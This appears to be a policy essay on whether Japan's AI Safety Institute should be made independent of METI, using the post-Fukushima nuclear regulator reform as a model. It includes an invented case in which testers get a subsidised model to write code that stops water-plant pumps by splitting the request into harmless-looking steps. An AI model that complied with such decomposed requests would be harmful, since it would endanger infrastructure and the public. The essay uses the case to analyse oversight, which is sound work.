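*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a 2026 paper about AI in policing, comes close to the argument from NISA. It warns that without a body able to say no, safety checks may just give cover to decisions that officials made for other reasons. It recommends a regulator that is independent of AI suppliers, the police and the parts of government that have "staked political capital on the productivity case". It also recommends giving this regulator legal powers, which goes further than moving it to a different ministry.

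Voluntary guidelines act as real constraints on companies in Japan, according to Shuo Wang of Tsinghua University and Hiromi Yokoyama of the University of Tokyo, whose study of Japan's approach KeAi Publishing summarises in *Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it*. They think companies comply because they care about their reputations and are used to following ministries' recommendations. J-AISI's guides may therefore affect companies' behaviour more than similar guides would elsewhere.

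However, NISA also relied on TEPCO to strengthen its plant voluntarily. Wang and Yokoyama caution that voluntary compliance protects poorly against rare, severe events.

### Tests that are still being invented

Nuclear inspectors could compare a building's strength with an agreed design guide, but governments have not agreed which AI models are powerful enough to need special rules. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10^25 calculations, while California and some other American states set the threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. In October 2026, members of the Cabinet Office's working group on the AI law said that the computing power a model needs would fall, so the rules should also be based on what models can do, as 日本時事新聞 reported.

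In early 2026 the Cabinet Office judged that Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) lacked the resources to build its own testing tools or carry out its own evaluations. The institute had paid the Japanese technology company NEC and others to develop a tool that checks whether an AI system gives harmful answers, and released it under its own name.

The lack of settled tests gives an institute a good reason to work closely with developers. In Mynavi News' *日本のAIセーフティをリードするAISI* (2026), Hiramoto explained that a product may pass a safety test and then change with each software update. His colleagues are working on a certification that would check both the product and how its maker manages updates. Following a product for years takes more cooperation from its maker than examining it once.

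But unsettled science also gives a promoting ministry more room to influence the result. Someone who wants a milder report can suggest an easier test, raise the score that counts as dangerous, or ask for another round of research. Each of these may have a respectable scientific reason, so outsiders would struggle to tell caution from interference.

AI also differs less from nuclear power than it seems to. Engineers had agreed on standards for many parts of a reactor, but the dispute over how large a tsunami could be resembled current arguments about AI tests.

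Early choices could last, because a test written as voluntary guidance could later determine which products are certified. The Cabinet Office's April 2026 plan calls for J-AISI to examine a certification scheme in the first year, with a formal system in place within about three years. On balance, the lack of agreed standards strengthens the nuclear comparison, even though it also makes a separate regulator harder to set up.

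### What an institute could lose by leaving

Access to models is the most obvious thing an institute could lose. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* presents institutes' focus on scientific evaluation rather than enforcement as a strength, because it lets them collaborate with developers. In April 2026 Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos for testing. It published its results six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to Satariano and Mozur (2026) in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat.

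A reasonable reply is that developers cooperate because the testers are skilled and cannot punish them, and both could remain true under another host. J-AISI also has less access to lose. The Cabinet Office describes the agreement with Anthropic as mainly covering information sharing, test development and exchanges of views, and does not list early access to new models among the main items. Still, a large ministry can offer a developer more than a small commission can, which may help when a company hesitates to cooperate.

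A hypothetical example shows how to weigh access against independence. Suppose ten important models come out each year, and two have serious faults that testing would reveal. An institute inside a ministry tests all ten but softens one bad finding in ten, so it properly reports 1.8 faults a year on average. An independent institute softens nothing but receives only eight of the ten models, so it reports 1.6. Independence helps only if the share of findings that the ministry's institute would soften is larger than the share of models that the independent one would not receive.

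Nobody has measured either share. The example also assumes that developers withhold models at random. If they withheld the ones that worried them most, independence would have a greater downside. On the other hand, readers who know that a ministry softens some reports may start to doubt all of them.

Pay and computing power are easier to replace. METI and IPA have been adjusting IPA's rules so that J-AISI can offer higher and more flexible salaries. A new body would need its own rules, which parliament could include in the law creating it. People also join for reasons other than pay. Many of the British institute's technical staff took a pay cut to join, according to Mint's *AI oversight*.

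Most of J-AISI's new money did not come from METI. The supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 gave the institute 8.8 billion yen (roughly 55 million dollars at the late-November exchange rate), about 23 times what it received from the previous year's supplementary budget. Part of this is for computing equipment and a place to run tests. The Cabinet Office could send the same sum to a body outside METI, although a supplementary budget does not guarantee money in later years.

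J-AISI also uses the work of national research bodies, several of which are not under METI, so it could probably continue to do so after a move. But in the Cabinet Office's view, J-AISI has not been able to direct their research. A small body without a minister's backing might find this even harder.

Political backing is a more serious concern, because an institute without a minister may have nobody to defend its budget. Formal independence does not fully protect a regulator from political pressure either. The American NRC had been separate from the promoters of nuclear power for about fifty years when presidential orders in 2025 put its rule-making under White House oversight and required faster licensing. The president also told it to consult the defence and energy departments about radiation limits, according to the AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence*.

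But an institute inside a ministry has even less protection. The British institute's mandate changed twice in 15 months, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). A founding statute might only slow a determined government, but the delay would give parliament and the public time to object.

The institute's staff could also lose influence over policy. J-AISI's director helped lead the study group on the 2025 AI law, and under the April plan the institute would give technical help with both voluntary and binding rules. Staff outside the ministry could still comment in public, as the NRA can on nuclear safety. But early private advice is often more useful, so they would still lose some influence.

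Part of the Japan AI Safety Institute's work is promoting AI. According to its slides, one of its working groups aims to help each industry adopt AI smoothly. Giving up that role would not obviously make anyone less safe.

Moving would also be disruptive, because managers would have to set up a new organisation while J-AISI is trying to double its staff and start testing powerful models. This may be a bigger immediate problem for J-AISI than losing access.

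### Companies as a source of capture

Most of the recent debate about capture in AI policy concerns companies rather than ministries. A 2024 study by Araujo, Fort and Guest, discussed in *Signals in the Noise*, found that AI safety institutes need to work closely with leading developers but risk capture if they do. Close cooperation can also make officials less keen on stricter enforcement. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) treats the influence of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on AI policy as regulatory capture. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, a 2025 article in the journal AI & Society adds that powerful companies could turn safety rules to their own advantage.

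Leaving a ministry could make this problem worse if the institute lost public money or computing power and had to rely on developers instead.

Dean W. Ball, an American policy analyst, goes further and opposes a central government regulator for AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argues that a regulator can be captured without corruption, and that many interest groups besides the industry could try to sway it. His objection applies to an independent commission as well as to METI, since any body with power over AI is worth influencing, but it is weaker against an institute that only tests and advises.

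The Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint prefers a state tester, which has no commercial conflicts of interest, and wants the British institute to have real powers. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told the columnist there should be a range of evaluators and that the institute "would be a good candidate". TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) also describes the institute's researchers as working away from the industry's conflicts of interest.

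Being independent of companies is different from being independent of a ministry. The 737 MAX case showed that a government body like the FAA, which the columnist names as a model for AI, can depend heavily on the company it checks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that members of parliament have questioned the British institute's independence, but it rates the institute's accountability as adequate because the institute publishes its evaluations and testing software.

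Hiramoto thinks safety and promotion support each other. He told Mynavi News that developers want to innovate with confidence and users want to choose safe products, so both need a good way to test AI. If countries agree on tests, Japanese suppliers will also find it easier to sell abroad. This is a sound reason to share technical knowledge, as in the two-task model when the tasks help each other. But it does not settle who should decide how to respond to a bad test result.

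Yokoyama sees Japan's urgent problem as the economic and social harm from leaving AI unused while the population ages and many industries run short of workers. A body concerned only with safety might overlook that harm. This is a good reason to have someone in government promote AI, but that person need not also oversee the testers.

### When the comparison becomes closer

The nuclear comparison becomes much closer once an institute's findings can trigger orders, as J-AISI's might under the draft amendment to Japan's AI law. Both METI and the company being evaluated would then have more to gain from a mild finding.

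Some members of the working group asked whether the government could demand reports when harm was only likely, before AI had infringed anyone's rights. If the new law allows this, a test result may be the only evidence available before anyone gets hurt, much as a tsunami estimate was before 2011.

The members also worried that Japan might be unable to enforce its rules against foreign companies, leaving domestic ones with most of the burden. J-AISI's findings would then matter most for the companies METI most wants to help, and METI's weaker interest in foreign developers would be much less reassuring.

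A certificate could have a similar effect without penalties. If hospitals or government offices bought only certified AI products, a failed test could keep a company out of an important market. J-AISI would still lack a regulator's legal powers, but its decisions would work rather like licences to sell to those customers.

The comparison is also closer when the state funds the developers whose models it tests. Jiji Press's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* reports that the July 2026 plan both expands J-AISI and commits the government to developing domestic AI, partly to avoid depending too much on any one country or company. That is a reasonable aim, but pursuing it would add to the conflict of interest that GENIAC creates for METI.

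South Korea, where one ministry enforces the AI law and oversees the safety institute, already comes close on both counts. According to the Korean news site OhmyNews, the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in November 2026 that the country should quickly obtain world-class AI by building on models the state and companies had developed together. If the institute found a serious fault in one of those models, Bae's ministry would have to decide whether to enforce the law against a project it had supported.

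## Which safeguards of the nuclear reform could be carried over to AI?

The government expects to submit a bill in 2027 to amend Japan's AI law, and parliament could use it to change J-AISI's position as well as its powers. J-AISI could adopt some of the NRA's safeguards without waiting for the bill. IPA can probably bind its own staff with an internal rule, and the cabinet can bind ministries with a decision. Only a statute can bind companies or stop a later minister from undoing these safeguards.

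The groupings in this table are judgements about what each change would require.

| NRA safeguard | Version for AI | Instrument | What could defeat it | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose information | A summary of every test by a fixed date | IPA rule and agreements with developers | A later IPA president drops the rule | Possible now |
| Records of contacts | J-AISI publishes its contacts with developers and promoting ministries | IPA rule | Informal calls, broad secrecy exemptions | Possible now |
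| Limits on donations and outside work | Staff declare outside interests and stay out of related tests | IPA rule | Undeclared ties | Possible now |
| Own budget request and separate accounts | A regular budget line for J-AISI | Budget line | Cuts in later years | Possible now |
| Part-time expert examiners | An outside panel rereads disputed results | IPA rule | Panel members with money from developers | Possible now |
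| Recommendations to ministries | J-AISI advises METI, which replies in public | Cabinet decision | A polite reply and no action | Possible now |
| No-return rule | Limits on moves to offices that fund AI developers | Cabinet decision, or a statute for a firmer rule | Exceptions | Partly possible now |
| Commissioners with fixed terms | An independent AI commission | Statute | Loyal appointees, terms that the cabinet does not renew | Only by law |
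| Power to investigate accidents | Power to demand logs and preserve evidence | Statute | Servers abroad, small fines | Only by law |
| New standards for old plants | New safety rules for services already on sale | Statute and guidelines | Copies that users have already downloaded | Only by law |
| Absorption of JNES | J-AISI tests for the commission | Statute | Loss of flexible pay | Only by law |
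| Three years away from industry, for commissioners | The same wait for testers | None | It would exclude too many specialists | Unsuitable |
| Broadcast meetings | Live discussion of test results | None | It would help attackers | Unsuitable |
| Approval before a restart | Approval before every launch | None | Reviews would outlast the models | Unsuitable |

### What IPA and the cabinet could do now

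The most useful quick change is probably a publication deadline. IPA's president could promise that J-AISI will publish a summary of every completed test within 60 days, whatever the result. Readers would then notice a missing report, and someone would have to explain it. J-AISI would need to write the deadline into its agreements with companies before testing began, because a company would have good reason to object after a bad result. A later president could drop the promise, but METI's minister could make that harder by adding the deadline to IPA's official goals, so that a late report would count against IPA in its yearly evaluation.

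A regular budget line would also help. In December 2025 the LDP asked for operating grants to J-AISI from both the Cabinet Office and METI, which parliament could provide in an ordinary budget. The party also wanted the Cabinet Office to share formal responsibility for J-AISI, and the Cabinet Office acknowledged in its April 2026 plan that this would require a change in the law. If the government packages the two proposals together, the grants may be delayed until the law is changed.

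Outside reviewers could protect a finding from pressure inside the government. The founding act of the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), in the NRA's English version, provides for committees of part-time examiners, whom the NRA appoints to two-year terms. Under the act's supplementary provisions, reproduced by the Cabinet Secretariat, the government must also recruit foreign specialists, including some to give an outside view of Japanese nuclear regulation. J-AISI could ask a similar panel to review any result that a developer or a ministry disputes. A tester from Britain or Canada would have no career in the Japanese civil service to protect. However, many AI experts have received money from developers, and the panel would see only the evidence that J-AISI's staff gave it.

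The AI Strategic Headquarters could let J-AISI make recommendations to ministries, as the NRA can, and require the ministries to reply publicly. J-AISI might then recommend that METI suspend its GENIAC support for a model until the developer fixed a fault. METI could refuse, but it would have to give its reasons.

### What needs a statute

After a nuclear accident, the NRA can enter a site, question people, take samples and order whoever holds the evidence to preserve it. The last power may be even more valuable for AI, because a developer can replace a faulty model in minutes and delete the records of what it did. A duty to keep the logs and the old version of the model, and to hand them over on request, would be more useful than a right to enter an office, because an inspector in Tokyo would find little there if the model ran on servers in the United States.

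The penalty would also need to be much larger. Anyone who obstructs one of the NRA's accident inspections faces a fine of at most 300,000 yen (about 1,900 dollars). A power company has a better reason to cooperate than the fine, since it needs the NRA's permission to run its reactors. A foreign AI company would need no such permission under the current draft.

Back-fitting, the reform's most important safety change, would suit many AI services better than it suits reactors. A company can add a filter to a service on its own servers overnight, whereas a sea wall takes years to build. According to Infobae, the draft bill would leave technical details to government guidelines, so that officials could revise them as models change. If the statute required services already on sale to meet each revision, it would have the same effect as back-fitting. Developers could not, however, update copies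 of open-weight models that people had already downloaded. It would also matter who writes the guidelines, since METI could use them to weaken the requirements without interfering in any single case.

### What would not transfer

Requiring a licence for every AI launch would be difficult. The NRA's review of the Tsuruga 2 restart took nine years, and an AI developer would replace a model many times in that period. Even a review of a few months would be hard to repeat for each update. The working group on the AI law has also rejected general regulation of AI development and use, so such a requirement has little political support.

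Open meetings are a good safeguard for policy decisions but a bad one for discussing unfixed hazards. If testers explained on camera how they got a model to help with a cyberattack, attackers could try the same method on other models. J-AISI could hold its policy discussions in public and publish test results in stages.

### The no-return rule and a small pool of specialists

Many ministries promote AI, so copying the NRA's no-return rule literally would leave an official on loan to J-AISI with few places to return to. The loans would also last only one or two years. In April, the Cabinet Office was seeking about 13 officials. Five would work on guides for particular industries, data quality and certification, and three on security. Three more would handle planning, money, personnel, internal rules and relations with ministries and companies.

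Few officials would volunteer if they could never return to their home ministries, and J-AISI would lose about a fifth of its planned staff of 60. The NRA itself may have started with a much narrower rule than its law suggests. Citing unnamed sources, Sekine reported in Asahi Shimbun's *METI ties to continue at new nuclear regulatory agency* that the rule would apply to only seven senior officials out of 485. The upper house's environment committee, in a resolution reproduced by the Cabinet Secretariat, asked the NRA to apply the rule without damaging officials' motivation.

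A better rule for J-AISI would depend on an official's work rather than rank. It would cover the three posts that control money and personnel, along with anyone who tests models or approves reports. For three years after leaving, these officials could not join an office that funds AI developers, such as METI's AI industry office, but they could return to other parts of METI. The cabinet could adopt this rule by decision, but a statute would make it harder to waive. The main danger is exceptions, which METI's AI office would probably request because it is short of the same expertise.

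Such a rule would do nothing about movement between J-AISI and companies. If the three-year wait that the government imposed on candidates for the first NRA commission applied to testers, J-AISI could lose many of them. Suppose it had 40 testers, and 12 of them had recently worked for six developers, two from each. A three-year ban would remove all 12, or 30 per cent of the team. If J-AISI only barred people from testing a former employer's models, it would lose two people from any one test, or 5 per cent of the team.

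This weaker rule cannot stop a tester from going easy on a company she hopes to join. J-AISI could require staff to disclose job talks with developers and remove them from tests of those developers' models. It could also pay a departing tester to wait six months before joining a company whose model she had examined. This would cost half a year's salary, a modest price if it makes the results more credible, but the wait might put off some recruits.

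### Contacts, trade secrets and security

IPA already discloses some discussions in part. A group of experts is revising the account of AI risks in the AI Guidelines for Business. About three weeks after the group's October 2026 meeting, IPA published a summary of what the experts said. But it withheld the secretariat's papers for all three of the group's meetings, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). Readers therefore can't see the drafts the experts were responding to, and a ministry could use those drafts to shape the outcome without the summary showing it.

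Companies have a much better case for secrecy than ministries do. According to 日本時事新聞, the working group noted in its outline of the new AI law that techniques for developing advanced models include many trade secrets. But a request from METI to postpone a report contains no trade secret. J-AISI could start by publishing a record of every contact with a ministry that promotes AI about a particular model or test. Recording every call would be impractical, since J-AISI and METI work together on the guidelines.

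J-AISI could publish information about its contacts with developers in two stages. It would name the company, the people present and the general subject within a week. It would publish the substance once the company had fixed the problem, or after 90 days, unless the details would still help an attacker. It would never have to publish the model's design. If J-AISI extended the 90 days, it would announce the extension, so that a company could not keep a finding secret indefinitely by promising to fix the problem.

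The Cabinet Office plans to use Japan's security clearance system to control J-AISI's sensitive information. This is sensible, because a foreign government may refuse to share what it knows about an attack if J-AISI might publish it. But officials could also use classification to hide awkward findings. The Board of Audit, which is independent of the cabinet, could give a few auditors clearance to check a sample of the withheld records against the reasons for withholding them.

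Parliament would need to write the duty into the law itself. In June 2012 the upper house's environment committee passed a non-binding resolution asking the NRA to make rules on contacts with organisations that promote nuclear energy, as well as with companies. The NRA's rules evidently fell short of what the committee wanted, since they left out contacts with other ministries until unrecorded talks with METI came to light in 2022.

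### The Personal Information Protection Commission as a precedent

Japan already has an independent commission for a digital subject, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). Founded in 2016, it enforces the country's privacy law, the Act on the Protection of Personal Information. It belongs to the Cabinet Office and is an Article 3 commission in the broad sense, because it follows the same model as the NRA. The prime minister appoints a chair and eight commissioners to five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of parliament. The act requires them to exercise their authority independently.

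Before 2017, ministers, including METI's, each enforced the privacy law in the industries they supervised. Parliament then transferred enforcement to the PIPC without waiting for a disaster like Fukushima. This transfer is a close precedent for taking a digital regulatory duty away from ministries that promote industry.

The PIPC can demand reports, inspect premises, recommend changes and issue orders. A company that defies an order can be fined up to 100 million yen, the same maximum that Nikkei reported for the AI bill. The match may be deliberate, because Infobae reports that the AI draft refers to Japan's other digital laws as a guide to the level of penalties.

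The PIPC has used its strongest powers cautiously. It issued its first orders in 2020, to two websites that published the personal details of bankrupt people. In June 2023 it warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data without consent, but did not issue an order. The law it enforces has also been weak. As Jiji Press explains, a company could keep its illegal profits if it stopped the violation after receiving a recommendation or an order. The draft AI bill would be just as lenient toward companies that comply at the last minute.

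In April 2026 the cabinet sent parliament a bill that would make repeat offenders pay the state an amount equal to those profits. The cabinet limited this charge to large cases, such as the sale of more than 1,000 people's data, after businesses worried that a broader charge would discourage the use of data. The same bill would let companies obtain sensitive data without consent for statistical purposes, partly to help AI development. The commissioners' independence protects their decisions in individual cases, but the cabinet still proposes the law they apply. The privacy act also tells the PIPC to consider how useful personal data is, including for new industries, so even this commission has concerns other than protection.

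The precedent is good evidence that Japan can set up an independent commission in a fast-changing field, but weak evidence that such a commission would act quickly or confront a company that METI supports. Parliament could make the PIPC responsible for the AI law, since it already has investigators and legal powers. But expertise in privacy is of little use in judging whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon, so the PIPC would still need J-AISI's testers.

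The NRA acquired its testers by absorbing JNES. The lower house's environment committee asked the government to preserve JNES employees' pay during the merger, according to the Cabinet Secretariat. J-AISI would be harder to absorb because it needs more flexible pay than the civil service allows. It would be better to keep J-AISI separate, with its own pay rules, and have the commission set its goals instead of METI's minister.

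### An invented case: a hazard in a subsidised model

The company, people and events in this case are invented. Hinode, a Japanese developer, has trained a model with computing power from METI's GENIAC programme. On 1 October, Hinode plans to switch the three million users of its chat service in Japan to the new model. It gives J-AISI access to the model on 1 September under a voluntary agreement.

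On 10 September a tester finds that the model will write working code to stop the pumps at a water treatment plant if the user divides the request into harmless-looking steps. The method works in 14 of 20 attempts. In this scenario, the amended AI law is in force and covers the service, and METI's minister makes recommendations and issues orders unless there is an independent commission. The real drafts have not settled who would do this.

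Under J-AISI's present host, an official in METI's AI industry office asks the institute to repeat the test with a filter that Hinode is still building. The request is reasonable, because the public would use the model with the filter, but it would delay the result until October. A METI employee on loan to J-AISI suggests calling a hazard serious only if the method works in at least 80 per cent of attempts. The model's rate is 70 per cent, so the finding would become minor with no change to the data.

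If the testers resist both suggestions, the draft report goes to IPA's managers. The METI official asks them to replace "working code" with "information of possible relevance to attackers", and to hold the report until after the launch for security reasons. METI must then decide whether Hinode's safeguards are inadequate. It can wait for the company's own inquiry, or recommend better monitoring even when only delaying the launch would protect the public. If Hinode ignores a strict recommendation, the minister can accept its excuse and issue no order.

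Under **protected publication**, J-AISI stays in IPA, but a statute gives its director the final say on reports, and its money no longer comes through METI. The statute also requires a short public notice within seven days of the first test that reveals a serious hazard, because a 60-day deadline would fall after the launch, which is three weeks away. On 17 September J-AISI announces, without describing the method, that the new model has an unfixed fault that could help with attacks on infrastructure.

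METI keeps its power over recommendations and orders, and it can still ask for more tests and argue about what counts as serious. But Hinode's customers now know about the fault, and the company may postpone the launch before METI decides anything. The drawbacks are that attackers learn from the notice what kind of weakness to look for, and that Hinode might refuse to give J-AISI its next model early.

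With **an independent commission**, J-AISI's testers would send the result to five commissioners, who would publish the notice and decide whether to make a recommendation. If they followed the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA)'s rules, the chair and at least two others would have to attend, and a majority would decide. METI could submit its view in writing, but its officials would have no vote. Former METI staff might still argue for the 80 per cent threshold if they held senior secretariat posts, as they did at the NRA in 2022.

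| Stage | What a promoting official could do | Present host | Protected publication | Independent commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Delay: ask for another round | Open | Open | Closed |
| Testing | Soften: argue for a higher threshold | Open | Open | Open through former colleagues |
| Publication | Soften: tone down the wording | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Publication | Delay: hold the report until after the launch | Open | Closed | Closed |
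| Recommendation | Delay: wait for the company's inquiry | Open | Open, but in public view | Closed |
| Recommendation | Soften: ask for too little | Open | Open, but in public view | Closed |
| Order | Delay or soften: accept a weak excuse | Open | Open, but in public view | Closed |

The number of these points matters because each gives an official another chance to succeed. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance is 10 per cent at each open point and that success at one does not affect the others. The chance of at least one success is then about 52 per cent under the present host and 10 per cent under the commission. Closing the two publication points would reduce the present host's figure to 41 per cent. If public attention also halved the chance at each of the three later points, the figure would fall to 31 per cent. A right to publish could therefore help about as much by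 making later decisions visible as by protecting the report itself.

The calculation leaves out pressure from Hinode, which could make the same arguments as METI at every stage. It also assumes that the law covers the model before launch. A new company with no users might fall outside the law until many people were using its service. If Hinode planned to release the model's weights for anyone to download, J-AISI's notice might be the last effective chance to stop the release.

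### Independence, speed, expertise and access

The commission would be the most independent of the three arrangements, although the prime minister would still choose the commissioners and the cabinet would propose their budget. Under protected publication, IPA's president, a METI appointee, could still replace a director after an unwelcome report. Besides granting a right to publish, the statute would need to give the director a fixed term and limit the grounds for dismissal, as the NRA's act does for commissioners.

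The present arrangement could be the fastest when everyone agrees, because one minister could take Hinode's case from a test to an order without handing it to another body. It could be the slowest when METI does not want to act, because nobody else can move the case forward. A commission would need time to hear Hinode's side and vote, so its law would need an emergency procedure. The NRA's chair can act alone only in certain listed emergencies, such as a nuclear accident or an armed attack.

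Setting up a commission would also take time. The NRA opened less than three months after the act creating it was published in the official gazette, but it started with NISA's staff. An AI commission would have no comparable regulator to take over. IPA could introduce a publication deadline within months, and parliament could add the statutory protection to the 2027 bill.

Expertise would depend more on pay and staff numbers than on which organisation hosted the testers. Under the Cabinet Office's April roadmap, J-AISI would have 100 staff by fiscal 2028, half the prime minister's target of 200. A commission that hired its own lawyers and managers would leave less of the same budget for testers. It might also fail to use its testers, as the NRA did at Hamaoka. Its law could therefore require a test by J-AISI before the commissioners closed a serious case.

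A new commission would have the most trouble securing access to foreign models, since it would have less to offer developers than a large ministry has. The new law's power to demand information would help under any of the arrangements, although it might not apply to a model before launch. In November 2026, Anthropic's Japanese arm proposed that several countries accept a single evaluation and report for each model, according to 日本時事新聞. This would save a small institute a lot of work, but J-AISI would have to trust tests it had not run, which might include little Japanese.

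Access to subsidised Japanese models is much easier to arrange. METI could require every developer that receives GENIAC support to give J-AISI its model before release and accept publication of the result. In the invented case, Hinode would then lose the subsidy if it withheld its next model. The requirement would work under all three arrangements, and METI could introduce it for new projects without changing the law. Officials who wanted a project to succeed might waive it, so METI would have to publish every waiver and the reason for it.
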